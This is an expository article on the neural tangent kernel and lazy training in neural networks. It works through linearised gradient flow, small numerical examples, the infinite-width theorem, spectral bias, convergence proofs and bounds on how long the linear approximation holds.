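# The neural tangent kernel and lazy training: what linearised gradient flow says about hidden representations

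## What does it mean to linearise the training of a network?

The neural tangent kernel describes how a neural network's outputs change as it trains by gradient descent. It uses a familiar idea from calculus, replacing a curved function with its tangent near a chosen point. Arthur Jacot, one of the three researchers who introduced the kernel in 2018, told Communications of the ACM, "We approximate the nonlinear model of neural networks by a local linear model." The main difficulty is that the approximation is local, while training can move a network far from where it started.

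A network is a function f that turns an input x, such as an image coded as a list of numbers, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the number of units in a layer is its width. The vector of activations that a hidden layer computes for an input is the input's hidden representation at that layer. The coefficients in the sums are the weights, which we collect into one long vector w. AlexNet, which won a well-known image recognition contest in 2012, had about 60 million weights, according to Quanta Magazine's *A New Link to an Old Model Could Crack the Mystery* (2021). Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, puts the number in the trillions for the strongest current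 models.

Training adjusts the weights so as to lower a loss L, a number that measures how far the outputs on a set of training examples lie from their targets. For one example with target y, the squared loss is ½(f(x) − y)². Gradient descent computes the gradient ∇L, which holds the slope of the loss along each weight, and moves all the weights a short way against it:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The step size η is the learning rate. If η shrinks towards zero while the number of steps grows, the jumps merge into a smooth path called gradient flow:

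dw/dt = −∇L(w)

Here t is training time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats the flow as an idealisation of small-step descent rather than a different algorithm. Results about finite steps need extra conditions on the step size, but they depend on the same quantities.

An experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient in a network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity. The equations of motion are known, but they are nonlinear and couple millions of variables. Linearisation is one way to make them tractable.

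"Linear" can mean two things here, and Simon and colleagues keep them apart. Strip the nonlinear functions out of the layers and the network becomes linear in its input x, although its output still contains products of weights from different layers. Linearising the training means the opposite choice. The dependence on x stays as crooked as it was, and only the dependence on the weights becomes a straight line. The tool for this is the Jacobian J(x), the row of derivatives of the output f(x) with respect to each weight. For a small change δ in the weights,

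f(x; w + δ) ≈ f(x; w) + J(x)·δ

A network with several outputs has one such row for each.

### The equation for the outputs

Gradient descent acts on weights, but what a user of the network sees is outputs. The chain rule translates the one into the other. The loss depends on the weights only through the outputs at the training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, so under gradient flow the weights move as

dw/dt = −Σᵢ J(xᵢ)ᵀ ∂L/∂f(xᵢ)

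The output at any input x, whether or not it belongs to the training set, moves at the rate df(x)/dt = J(x)·dw/dt. Substituting the first line into the second gives

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θₜ(x, xᵢ) ∂L/∂f(xᵢ), with Θₜ(x, x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ

The subscript t is a reminder that J depends on the weights at time t. The function Θₜ is the empirical tangent kernel.

Each training example contributes a product of two factors. The derivative ∂L/∂f(xᵢ) is the error signal, which for the squared loss is f(xᵢ) − yᵢ, the amount by which the output overshoots its target. The factor Θₜ(x, xᵢ) sets how strongly that error moves the output at x. In machine learning, a kernel measures the similarity of two inputs by assigning each a list of features and taking the inner product of the lists. In the tangent kernel, the features of x are the entries of J(x), one for each weight. Two inputs therefore count as similar when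 the same weight changes move both outputs. Zhao notes that a step that changes the prediction on one of them will then tend to change the prediction on the other in a related direction. Similarity under this kernel may not match how alike two photographs look to a person.

The output equation holds exactly at every instant of gradient flow for any network whose output is differentiable in its weights, including a trained language model. It does not require the network to be wide, the weights to be random or training to have just begun.

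The equation is not closed. Using it at time t requires Θₜ, which depends on the weights at time t, and finding those weights requires running the training that the equation was meant to describe. Halverson notes that the kernel is also inconvenient because it is a sum over every parameter, changes during training, and depends on the random initial weights. It is also large. For a classifier with ten outputs and 50,000 training images, the full kernel matrix has 500,000 rows and 500,000 columns. The approximation is to replace Θₜ with its initial value, Θ₀, throughout training. The equation then involves only the outputs, and for the squared loss one can solve it by hand.

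### One step on a three-weight network

The smallest network with a hidden layer has one hidden unit. Let the unit compute b·x from a two-dimensional input, with no nonlinear function, and let the output multiply the result by a:

f(x) = a(b·x)

The three weights are a and the two components of b. The output is linear in x but not in the weights, because a multiplies b. Training starts from a = 1 and b = (1, 1) and uses the squared loss on a single input, x₁ = (1, 0), with target 2. We also track the output at a second input, x₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which has no target.

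The derivative of f with respect to a is b·x, and with respect to b it is ax. So J(x₁) = (1, 1, 0) and J(x₂) = (1.4, 0.6, 0.8). The kernel values are inner products of these rows:

Θ₀(x₁, x₁) = 1 + 1 + 0 = 2

Θ₀(x₂, x₁) = 1.4 + 0.6 + 0 = 2

The network's output at x₁ is 1, so the error signal is 1 − 2 = −1. With a step of size 0.1, the kernel predicts a change of 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2 at both inputs.

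The actual step adds 0.1 times J(x₁) to the weights, which gives a = 1.1 and b = (1.1, 1). The new output is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 at x₁ and 1.1 × 1.46 = 1.606 at x₂.

| Input | Output before | Kernel value with x₁ | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| x₂ = (0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.206 |

The errors of 0.01 and 0.006 arise because both a and b moved, and the true output contains the product of their movements, which a tangent leaves out. At x₁ that product is 0.1 × 0.1. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Score-based Generative Models* (2026) calls this gap between an exact one-step update and its first-order kernel approximation the "nonlinear remainder". The remainder shrinks with the square of the step size, whereas the change in output shrinks only in proportion to the step size. A step of 0.01 would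 change the output at x₁ by 0.0201, against a prediction of 0.02, so the relative error would fall from about 5 per cent to half a per cent. The remainder vanishes in the limit of gradient flow, which is why the output equation can be exact for a network that is not linear in its weights.

The behaviour at x₂ deserves a second look. The two inputs both have length 1 and their inner product is only 0.6, yet the output at x₂ moves about as far as the output at the input that the step was training. Of the kernel value of 2 between them, 1.4 comes from a, a weight that scales the output at every input, and 0.6 comes from b. If 1.4 was already the right answer at x₂, the step has spoiled it. The kernel gives the size of the side effect and is indifferent to whether anyone wanted it. (The hidden unit b·x moved too, which is a matter for the same kind of calculation one layer down.)

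### Three objects that share a name

Much confusion about the neural tangent kernel comes from running together things that only coincide in a limit.

The empirical tangent kernel Θₜ is computed from the network's current weights, so it changes whenever they do. In the example, a single step raises Θ(x₁, x₁) from 2 to 2.42 and Θ(x₂, x₁) from 2 to about 2.33, and predicting the next step accurately requires these new values.

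The linearised model is a different function from the network. Fix a starting point w₀ and define

g(x; w) = f(x; w₀) + J₀(x)·(w − w₀)

where J₀ is the Jacobian at w₀. If one trains g in place of f, its kernel is Θ₀ for ever, because the derivatives of a straight line do not change. For g the kernel's forecast is exact even when the steps are large. In the example g reaches 1.2 at x₁ after one step and 1.36 after two, while the real network reaches 1.21 and then about 1.41. The gap has grown from 0.01 to 0.05 in a single further step, partly because the real network's kernel has grown and the linearised one has not.

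Zhao calls the linearised model a "mathematical comparison system", meant to be compared with the real network rather than used in practice. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) define it for any smooth model with parameters, not only neural networks. They point out that the true and linearised paths are always close at the beginning of training, and they use "lazy training" for the less expected case in which the paths stay close until training stops.

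The infinite-width kernel, finally, belongs to no particular network. It is a property of an architecture together with a rule for drawing the initial weights. To see where it comes from, widen the example to m hidden units:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ(bᵣ·x)

and draw every aᵣ and every component of every bᵣ independently from a standard normal distribution. The kernel at the start is then an average over the units,

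Θ₀(x, x′) = (1/m) Σᵣ [(bᵣ·x)(bᵣ·x′) + aᵣ²(x·x′)]

Halverson shows that, for networks with one hidden layer, the average converges to its expected value as m grows, whatever the draw, by the law of large numbers. Here that value is 2(x·x′). For x₁ with itself it is 2, which happens to match the one-unit network above, but for x₂ with x₁ it is 1.2, where the one-unit network had 2. The infinite-width kernel would have predicted a change of 0.12 at x₂, when the true change was 0.206.

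The difference between a network's own initial kernel and the infinite-width kernel matters at realistic widths, as well as in a network with one hidden unit. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) trained a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units each on 256 images from two classes. They compared its training with predictions from each kernel, and the network's own kernel predicted it better. They explain this by how quickly two quantities shrink as the width n grows. The distance between a network's initial kernel and the limit shrinks like 1/√n, while the amount by which the kernel moves during training shrank roughly like 1/n in their measurements. For a wide but finite network, freezing the kernel therefore introduces less error than replacing it with the limit. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*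 (2025) cites several findings that finite networks deviate considerably from infinite-width predictions, and supplies a method, borrowed from quantum field theory, for computing corrections in powers of 1/n.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, use the name for both the kernel that varies during training and its fixed limit, and Halverson follows them. Lee and colleagues call the first kernel "empirical" and the second "analytic". *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) describes the limit as "time-invariant" and "deterministic", and these adjectives are a good way to tell which kernel an author means. It is safest to reserve "neural tangent kernel", or NTK, for the limit. The distinction matters because theorems about infinite width do not justify treating a large model's empirical kernel as fixed, and a measurement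 showing that this kernel moves during training does not refute those theorems.

### Where the idea came from

Quanta Magazine traces the study of infinitely wide networks to Radford Neal, who showed in 1994 that a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer and random weights is equivalent to a Gaussian process, whose behaviour a kernel describes completely. In 2017 two groups extended the result to deep networks. These results applied only to networks before training. In 2018 Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler extended the connection with kernels to training. They derived the output equation and proved that, in a suitable limit of infinite width, its kernel is no longer random at the start and stays constant throughout training. This kernel depends on the network's depth, the nonlinear function and the variance of the initial weights, but not on the training data. Other groups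 reached related results at about the same time.

According to EPFL's *NTK*, the institute's account of its researchers' work, the kernel gave researchers a new way to study two old questions, whether training reaches the best attainable score or gets stuck before then, and how a network extrapolates to data it was not trained on. For very wide networks, both became questions about a fixed kernel, a subject mathematicians already knew a great deal about.

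The drawback of this simplicity is that hidden representations change only negligibly in the limit that Jacot and colleagues studied, as Simon and colleagues stress, even though the outputs change a great deal. Most people think of deep learning as a network adapting its representations to the data. The exact output equation avoids this drawback because it holds at every moment even for networks whose representations change, and the same chain rule also applies to hidden activations. The question is how much this moment-by-moment linear description can reveal about how training shapes hidden representations, and how long its predictions stay accurate once the kernel begins to change, in both small networks and large language models.

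## What does training do if the kernel never changes?

In the infinite-width limit, the kernel stays constant during training on its own. Jacot and colleagues proved this for networks with a particular parameterisation.

### The infinite-width theorem

Take a fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the layer before. Layer l has mₗ units, and layer 0 is the input. Write α⁽ˡ⁾ for the activations of layer l, h⁽ˡ⁾ for its weighted sums, called preactivations, and σ for the nonlinear function:

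h⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x) = (1/√mₗ) W⁽ˡ⁾α⁽ˡ⁾(x) + βb⁽ˡ⁾

α⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x) = σ(h⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x))

The output is the last layer's h. W is a matrix of weights, b holds the biases (constants added to each sum), and β scales the biases. Every entry of W and b starts as an independent draw from a standard normal distribution.

Most practitioners omit the factor 1/√mₗ and draw smaller initial weights instead. The two versions can represent the same functions, but the factor also multiplies the derivative with respect to each weight, so it changes how fast the weights move. Lee and colleagues showed that the two versions train identically once each layer's learning rate is rescaled to suit its width, and that the linear behaviour appears in both.

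The theorem has two parts. First, as the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity, the kernel at initialisation converges to a fixed function Θ(x, x′). Second, in the same limit, the kernel stays at Θ during training for any finite stretch of time. The proof of the second part takes the widths to infinity one layer after another, and it requires σ to be smooth and the total error signal over the stretch to stay bounded. Squared loss meets the last condition because the error only shrinks. If the network has several outputs, each has the same kernel Θ, and an error in one does not change the others.

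A recursion gives Θ layer by layer. Besides Θ itself it needs a covariance S and a slope term D:

S⁽¹⁾(x, x′) = x·x′/m₀ + β²

S⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x′) = E[σ(u)σ(v)] + β²

D⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x′) = E[σ′(u)σ′(v)]

Θ⁽¹⁾ = S⁽¹⁾

Θ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Θ⁽ˡ⁾ × D⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ + S⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾

Here u and v are the preactivations of one unit in layer l for the inputs x and x′. Over the random draw of the weights, they are jointly normal with mean zero, and S⁽ˡ⁾ gives their variances and covariance. E is the average over that draw, and σ′ is the derivative of σ.

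The term S⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ in the last line comes from the newest layer of weights. The derivative of a weighted sum with respect to its weights is the list of incoming activations, so the inner product of two such derivatives measures how similar those activations are for the two inputs. The biases add β².

The product Θ⁽ˡ⁾ × D⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ is the contribution of all the earlier weights. Θ⁽ˡ⁾ measures how changes in those weights move the preactivations of layer l at both inputs together. This movement then passes through σ, whose slope scales it. ReLU, a common choice for σ, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so its slope is 1 or 0, and D is the probability that a random unit is active for both inputs. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, give the same recursion. They point out that S already describes the untrained network and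 that gradient training adds D.

As a check, take one hidden layer with no biases, no factor 1/m₀ and no nonlinear function. Then D is 1, both terms equal x·x′, and Θ is 2(x·x′), the value we found earlier for the wide linear network. With ReLU the result depends on the angle φ between the inputs. For inputs of length 1,

D = (π − φ)/2π

S = (sin φ + (π − φ) cos φ)/2π

For the inputs used before, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8), cos φ is 0.6. This gives D = 0.352 and S = 0.339, so Θ(x₁, x₂) = 0.6 × 0.352 + 0.339 = 0.55. Θ is 1 for either input paired with itself.

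### Solving the equation for squared loss

Collect the outputs on the n training inputs into a vector f, the targets into y, and the kernel values Θ(xᵢ, xⱼ) into an n × n matrix K. It helps to put the learning rate η back into the flow, so that t counts steps of gradient descent. With squared loss, the output equation is then

df/dt = −ηK(f − y)

K is symmetric, so it has n perpendicular eigenvectors, directions that K stretches by a factor λₖ without turning. Write the error f − y as a sum of components along them. Each component obeys its own equation and ignores the rest:

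cₖ(t) = cₖ(0) exp(−ηλₖt)

Gradient descent with finite steps instead multiplies the component by 1 − ηλₖ at each step, so the component shrinks only if η is below 2/λₖ. The largest eigenvalue therefore limits the learning rate, and the smallest one determines how long training takes.

For the two inputs above, K has 1 on the diagonal and 0.55 off it. Its eigenvalues are 1.55, along the direction in which both outputs move together, and 0.45, along the direction in which they move apart. Suppose the network starts with output 0 at both inputs and the targets are 2 and 1. The error then consists of an average of 1.5 and a half-difference of 0.5. With η = 1:

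| Time | Error in the average | Error in the half-difference | Output at x₁ (target 2) | Output at x₂ (target 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.36 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 1.73 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.99 | 1.01 |

The network learns the average of the two targets well before it learns the difference between them. The output at x₂ reaches its target by time 1, overshoots, and then comes back. It overshoots because the error at x₁ is still large at time 1, and the kernel value of 0.55 between the inputs means that correcting this error also moves the output at x₂. The error on a single example can therefore grow for a while, even though each component of the error shrinks steadily.

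### Spectral bias

Gradient descent fits the components of the target with large eigenvalues first, an ordering researchers call spectral bias. Jacot and colleagues computed the leading eigenvalues for 512 images of handwritten digits as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, using a network of width 10,000 to approximate the infinite-width limit. At their learning rate of 1, these values imply that the error halves about every 15 steps along the first component, every 640 along the second and every 890 along the third. The first component is almost a constant function, so the network fits the overall level of its output long before it fits anything that distinguishes one digit from another.

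Jacot and colleagues also tested the solution directly by training networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a target that differed from the initial output only along the second component. In the infinite-width limit, the outputs should move to the target in a straight line, and the wider networks strayed less from it. The narrower networks converged faster. Jacot and colleagues suggest that the kernels of these networks grew during training, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate.

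Which functions have large eigenvalues depends on the kernel and the data, but they are often the smooth ones. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, illustrate this with ordinary linear regression on Legendre polynomials, which wiggle more as their degree rises. In the usual normalisation, the eigenvalues fall roughly as one over the degree. Gradient descent therefore fits the low-degree part of the data first, then uses the high degrees to fit the remainder, which is largely noise. They report that this behaviour carries over almost unchanged to networks with a fixed kernel. This is also a reason to stop training early, before the network has fitted the noise.

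The same bias is a disadvantage when the target lies mainly along components with small eigenvalues. If a component's eigenvalue is zero, training never reduces the error along that component. For two-dimensional inputs, the linear network's kernel 2(x·x′) gives a matrix with at most two nonzero eigenvalues, however many examples there are, because the network can only fit functions linear in x. Jacot and colleagues proved that no eigenvalue is zero for distinct inputs of length 1 if the network has at least one hidden layer and σ is not a polynomial.

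### Where training ends

With every eigenvalue positive, the outputs on the training inputs converge to their targets. The output equation also gives the movement at any other input x. Write k(x) for the row of kernel values between x and the training inputs, and f₀ for the initial outputs on those inputs. Adding up the movement over all time gives

f∞(x) = k(x)K⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − k(x)K⁻¹f₀]

The term k(x)K⁻¹y is the prediction of kernel regression, a method much older than the NTK. The prediction is a weighted sum of kernel values, with the weights set so that it matches every training target exactly. In the example, the weights are 2.08 for x₁ and −0.14 for x₂. For the new input (0.8, 0.6), the kernel values are 0.73 and 0.92, so the prediction is 1.39, which can be calculated without training the network.

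The bracketed term is the remainder of the network's random initial function. It vanishes at the training inputs, where training has corrected the initial output, but not elsewhere. Two infinitely wide networks with different initial weights therefore give the same outputs on the training data but different outputs away from it. The bracketed term averages to zero over many initial draws, so the average of many such networks is exactly kernel regression. The term is also small when the network's initial outputs are close to zero.

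If we train only the last layer and leave the others at their random values, the network is exactly linear in the weights being trained, and its kernel is S instead of Θ. Lee and colleagues point out that the final outputs are then samples from a Bayesian posterior, obtained by taking the random networks as a prior and conditioning on the data. Training all the layers also gives normally distributed outputs, but in general their distribution is not the posterior of any probabilistic model.

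### How closely finite networks follow the solution

Lee and colleagues extended the theorem to networks whose hidden widths all grow together and to finite steps as well as gradient flow, and they bounded the error over the whole of training. For squared loss and a learning rate below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), the gap between a network of width m and its linearised model is of order 1/√m throughout training, with probability close to 1. The total distance the weights move stays bounded as the network grows, even though the number of weights rises as m². Each weight hardly moves, but together these small changes alter the output by a finite amount.

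Their experiments compared predicted and actual training at several widths. In one, they trained 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, on 128 examples and tracked the mean and spread of the outputs at points on a line between two training inputs. Both followed the formula closely throughout training, and the prediction for training only the last layer was visibly different. In another, they trained a residual network, in which each block adds its result to its input, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Every layer had 1,024 channels, the convolutional counterpart of width. They trained the linearised model separately in the same way, and its outputs, loss and accuracy stayed close to the network's.

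They overlay the two models' curves and describe the match as "remarkably good agreement". They used wide networks and learning rates small enough for gradient flow to be a good approximation. The gap between the models shrank as width grew but increased with the number of training examples, so a width that is enough for 256 images may be too small for 50,000. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, outputs can keep growing indefinitely. If the models already differed before that growth began, the gap became much larger late in training.

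### A dissenting experiment

Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) came to a more negative conclusion in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*. They tested a 2019 theorem by Arora and colleagues, which equates a sufficiently wide trained network with kernel regression. In each of 50 trials they generated 1,000 data points with 15-dimensional inputs, drawing the targets from a random process whose covariance was an NTK. They used two thirds of the points for training and the rest for testing. They trained networks with one hidden layer for 3,000 passes through the data and networks with two for 6,000, with 10,000 ReLU units in each layer. The table gives the average root mean squared error on the test points.

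| Predictor | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| Regression with Jacot and colleagues' NTK | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Regression with an NTK without biases | 0.081 | 0.084 |
| Regression with the kernel S | 0.063 | 0.064 |

The networks' errors were about three times those of the matching regressions. Adding a second layer cut the network's error by 7 per cent but barely changed, or slightly raised, the regressions' error. Liu and colleagues conclude that the equivalence does not hold well in practice.

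This result is consistent with the infinite-width theorem. Training an infinitely wide network indefinitely leads to kernel regression, but these networks had finite width and were trained for a finite time. Unfinished training alone could produce a gap, because components with small eigenvalues take a long time to fit.

The leftover from the initial output explains only part of it. It is the error kernel regression would make in predicting the network's own initial function. If the one-layer networks started with the variances that the kernel formula assumes, this error cannot exceed the regression's error of 0.063 on these targets, since S is only one part of Θ. Together, the two errors would be at most about 0.09, well short of 0.207. The rest must come from unfinished training, a moving kernel, or a mismatch between the networks and the formula. Measuring the training error, and the kernel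 before and after training, would help separate these causes.

Liu and colleagues also find it suspicious that the kernel S, which describes an untrained network, predicts as well as the NTK. But regression with S does learn from the data, since it is equivalent to training the last layer. Equally good predictions on smooth targets are not a reason to doubt either kernel.

The results of Liu and colleagues conflict with those of Lee and colleagues less than they appear to. Lee and colleagues compared networks with the formula at the same point in training, included the effect of the initial output, and mostly used smaller training sets. Liu and colleagues compared networks with the final regression alone. Their experiment is a good reason not to use that regression as a stand-in for a trained network, even at width 10,000.

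### What the convergence proofs gained

Large neural networks routinely fit their training data perfectly, even with random labels. They do so although their loss is not convex in the weights, which means gradient descent could get stuck in a local minimum. Several proofs from 2018 used the nearly constant kernel to explain why training still succeeds.

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, studied one hidden layer of m ReLU units. In the main version of their proof, only the weights into that layer are trained. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix, which is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. Their argument is a loop:

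1. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of the network's own kernel matrix stays above λ₀/2, the squared error falls at least as fast as exp(−λ₀t).
2. The gradient shrinks along with the error, so the total distance that any unit's weights travel is finite, and it is proportional to 1/√m.
3. A ReLU unit affects this kernel only through whether it is on or off for each input. If its weights move very little, it rarely switches.
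4. The kernel therefore stays close to its initial value, and the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2.

For large enough width m, this argument holds and the training error goes to zero. The kernel can change during training as long as its smallest eigenvalue stays bounded away from zero. This guarantee covers finite-width networks trained for unlimited time, whereas the original theorem covered infinitely wide networks trained for finite time.

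The proof requires a network width m of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For 1,000 examples, the n⁶ factor alone is 10¹⁸.

Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, extended the argument to deep networks with smooth nonlinear functions and reduced the required width's dependence on the number of examples, n, to n⁴. For fully connected networks the required width still grew exponentially with depth, because each layer can multiply a small disturbance by a constant. In a residual network with H layers, each layer multiplies the disturbance by only about 1 + 1/H, so its total growth stays bounded and a width polynomial in H is enough. They call even these widths "still very large", and note that in realistic networks the number of weights, rather than the width, is a constant multiple of n.

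Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, removed the exponential dependence on depth for fully connected ReLU networks and covered stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of examples at each step. The width their proof requires is polynomial in the number of examples, the depth and the inverse of the smallest distance between two inputs. They do not state the exponents, though Du, Lee and colleagues put the requirement at n³⁰H³⁰. The proofs work at all these widths, but they don't show that a narrower network would fail.

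The proofs are about training error. Du and colleagues acknowledge in their deep-network paper that existing guarantees for new data covered only cases where kernel methods also succeed. Allen-Zhu and colleagues add that, in practice, training often moves the weights outside the neighbourhood of their initial values where the theorems hold. They examined the loss of an ordinary image classifier during training and found that the gradient was still large enough to keep reducing it. A network can evidently keep fitting its data after the argument from a nearly constant kernel no longer applies.

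## When does training stay close to its linearisation?

The convergence proofs keep the kernel nearly constant by making the network extremely wide. Chizat and colleagues showed that width is only one way to do this. Almost any smooth model can train lazily, even one with two weights, if its output starts close to zero and responds strongly enough to small changes in the weights. They attribute lazy training to the model's scale, which practitioners often set without noticing when they choose the size of the initial weights or a constant that multiplies the output.

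### Comparing the loss with the Jacobian

A linearised model becomes inaccurate when the real network's Jacobian changes. How much the Jacobian changes during training depends on how far the weights must move to reduce the loss.

Write h(w) for the network's outputs on all the training inputs, as a function of the weights, and y* for the targets. Dh is the Jacobian of h, and D²h, its second derivative, measures how quickly the Jacobian changes as the weights move. Now take one small gradient step of size η from the initial weights w₀. The loss L falls by a fraction of about

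η‖∇L‖² / L

and the Jacobian changes by a fraction of at most

η‖∇L‖·‖D²h‖ / ‖Dh‖

Here ‖Dh‖ is the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch a change in the weights into a change in the outputs. Its square is the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. Training is lazy when the loss falls by a much larger fraction than the Jacobian changes. For the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues reduce this to a condition on a single number:

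κ = ‖h(w₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖² ≪ 1

κ is also a rough estimate of the relative change in the Jacobian by the end of training. To correct the outputs, the weights have to move a distance of about ‖h(w₀) − y*‖/‖Dh‖. Multiplying this distance by ‖D²h‖ gives the change in the Jacobian, and dividing that change by ‖Dh‖ gives κ.

The forecast assumes that the error lies in the direction to which the outputs respond most strongly. If part of the error lies in a direction with a small eigenvalue, the weights must move further to remove it, and κ underestimates how far training departs from its linearisation by the time the fit is perfect. A large κ does not rule out lazy training, because a small κ is sufficient for it but not necessary.

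### A network with two weights

With its input fixed at 1, the one-unit network from the first section computes f = ab, where b is the hidden value. The Jacobian is (b, a), so the kernel is a² + b². The Hessian norm ‖D²f‖ is 1 everywhere. Suppose training has to raise the output by 1.

If a = b = 1, the output starts at 1, the target is 2, and κ = 1/2. Gradient flow moves both weights equally until each reaches √2, about 1.414.

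If a = b = 10, the product starts at 100. We subtract this constant, so the model's output is ab − 100, and set the target to 1. The output must again rise by 1, but now κ = 1/200. Both weights stop at √101, or about 10.05.

| | Start at a = b = 1 | Start at a = b = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Kernel before and after training | 2 and 4 | 200 and 202 |
| Growth of the hidden value | 41% | 0.5% |
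| Largest gap between the outputs of the network and its linearised model | 0.135 | 0.0016 |

The forecast from κ is close in both cases. A step that removes 4 per cent of the initial loss changes the Jacobian by 1 per cent in the first network and by 0.01 per cent in the second. Both networks end with zero error after the same change in output, so the final training loss does not show that the hidden value grew by 41 per cent in the first and barely changed in the second.

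Subtracting the starting output is essential, because large weights alone do not make training lazy if training must first undo a large initial output. Without the subtraction, a network that starts at a = b = 10 and has a target of 1 must bring its output down from 100. Its initial error is 99 and κ is 0.495. Training shrinks both weights from 10 to 1, and the kernel falls from 200 to 2.

### Three sources of scale

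The most direct way to change the scale is to multiply the output by a constant α. This multiplies the kernel by α², which would speed up training by the same factor, so Chizat and colleagues also divide the loss by α². The criterion becomes

κ = (1/α) ‖αh(w₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

If the initial output is zero, κ is proportional to 1/α. One can make it zero by subtracting the initial output, as above, or by creating the hidden units in pairs with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights. The contributions of the two units in each pair cancel at the start, but the units can move apart during training.

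Larger initial weights have the same effect in a homogeneous model, where multiplying all the weights by λ multiplies the output by λ^q. A ReLU network without biases is homogeneous, and q is its number of weight layers. Multiplying its initial weights by λ is equivalent to setting α to λ^q. In the two-weight network q is 2, so starting with weights ten times as large made κ a hundred times smaller.

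Width can also supply the scale. Take a network with one hidden layer of m units and a constant α(m) in front of their sum:

h(w) = α(m) Σᵣ φ(θᵣ)

where θᵣ holds the weights of unit r and φ is the unit's contribution, which averages to zero over the random initial weights. Three estimates give κ. The contributions largely cancel, so the initial output has a size of about √m·α(m). The squared norm of the Jacobian adds up over the units and is about m·α(m)². The second derivative is only of order α(m), however many units there are, because no two units share a weight. Together these give

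κ ≲ 1/√m + 1/(m·α(m))

With α(m) = 1/√m, the choice in the infinite-width theorem, both terms shrink as the network widens, and training becomes lazy. Training also becomes lazy for any other α(m) that shrinks more slowly than 1/m. In the critical case, α(m) = 1/m, the second term stays constant, and the units move by a finite amount even in the limit of infinite width.

Networks with more layers allow less choice of initial variance. Chizat and colleagues point out that if the initial weights are independent with mean zero, their variance essentially must be proportional to 1/width, or the initial gradients explode or vanish in very large networks. With that variance, the infinite-width theorem applies.

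### How long the approximation lasts

The criterion κ comes from a single step. To cover a whole training run, Chizat and colleagues proved several bounds for gradient flow on the rescaled loss. Below, w(t) is the path of the real model's weights and w̄(t) is the path of the weights in the linearised model h̄.

The most general bound covers training up to a fixed time T. If h(w₀) = 0, then for all t up to T, as α grows,

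‖w(t) − w₀‖ = O(1/α)

‖w(t) − w̄(t)‖ = O(1/α²)

‖αh(w(t)) − αh̄(w̄(t))‖ = O(1/α)

As α grows, the weights move less, but the factor α turns their small movement into a finite change in the output. The weight paths of the original and linearised models differ by even less than the distance they travel, and this does not require the loss to be convex.

The weakness of this result lies in the constants, which can grow exponentially with T. Let Δ be the gap between the two models' outputs. It grows partly because the real kernel has changed, which contributes at most C₁/α. It can also feed on itself, because models with different outputs receive different error signals, and this contributes at most C₂Δ. The resulting bound is

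Δ(t) ≤ (C₁/(αC₂)) · (exp(C₂t) − 1)

With C₂ = 1 and t = 10, the factor in the last bracket is already about 22,000.

For the squared loss, by contrast, the feedback tends to narrow the gap between the two models. The model closer to the target has a weaker error signal, so the other tends to catch up. Only the changing kernel then widens the gap, and the bound no longer has an exponential factor. After the equivalent of N gradient steps, the gap is at most about N²κ times the initial error, where κ now uses the steepest slopes near w₀ instead of the slopes at w₀ itself. In the two-weight network that starts at 10, this gives a bound of 0.045 after three steps, while the true gap never exceeds 0.0016. The bound is loose, but it doesn't depend on the kernel's small eigenvalues. Chizat and colleagues therefore consider it informative for large problems, where people usually stop training long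 before it converges.

A bound that holds for all time requires two further assumptions. The loss must be strongly convex in the outputs, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola, and the smallest eigenvalue λ_min of the initial kernel matrix must be positive. If α is then large enough, the error falls exponentially, and for the squared loss it falls at least as fast as exp(−λ_min·t/4). The weights then move only a finite distance, as in the convergence proofs. If h(w₀) = 0, the gap between the two models' outputs stays of order 1/α at all times.

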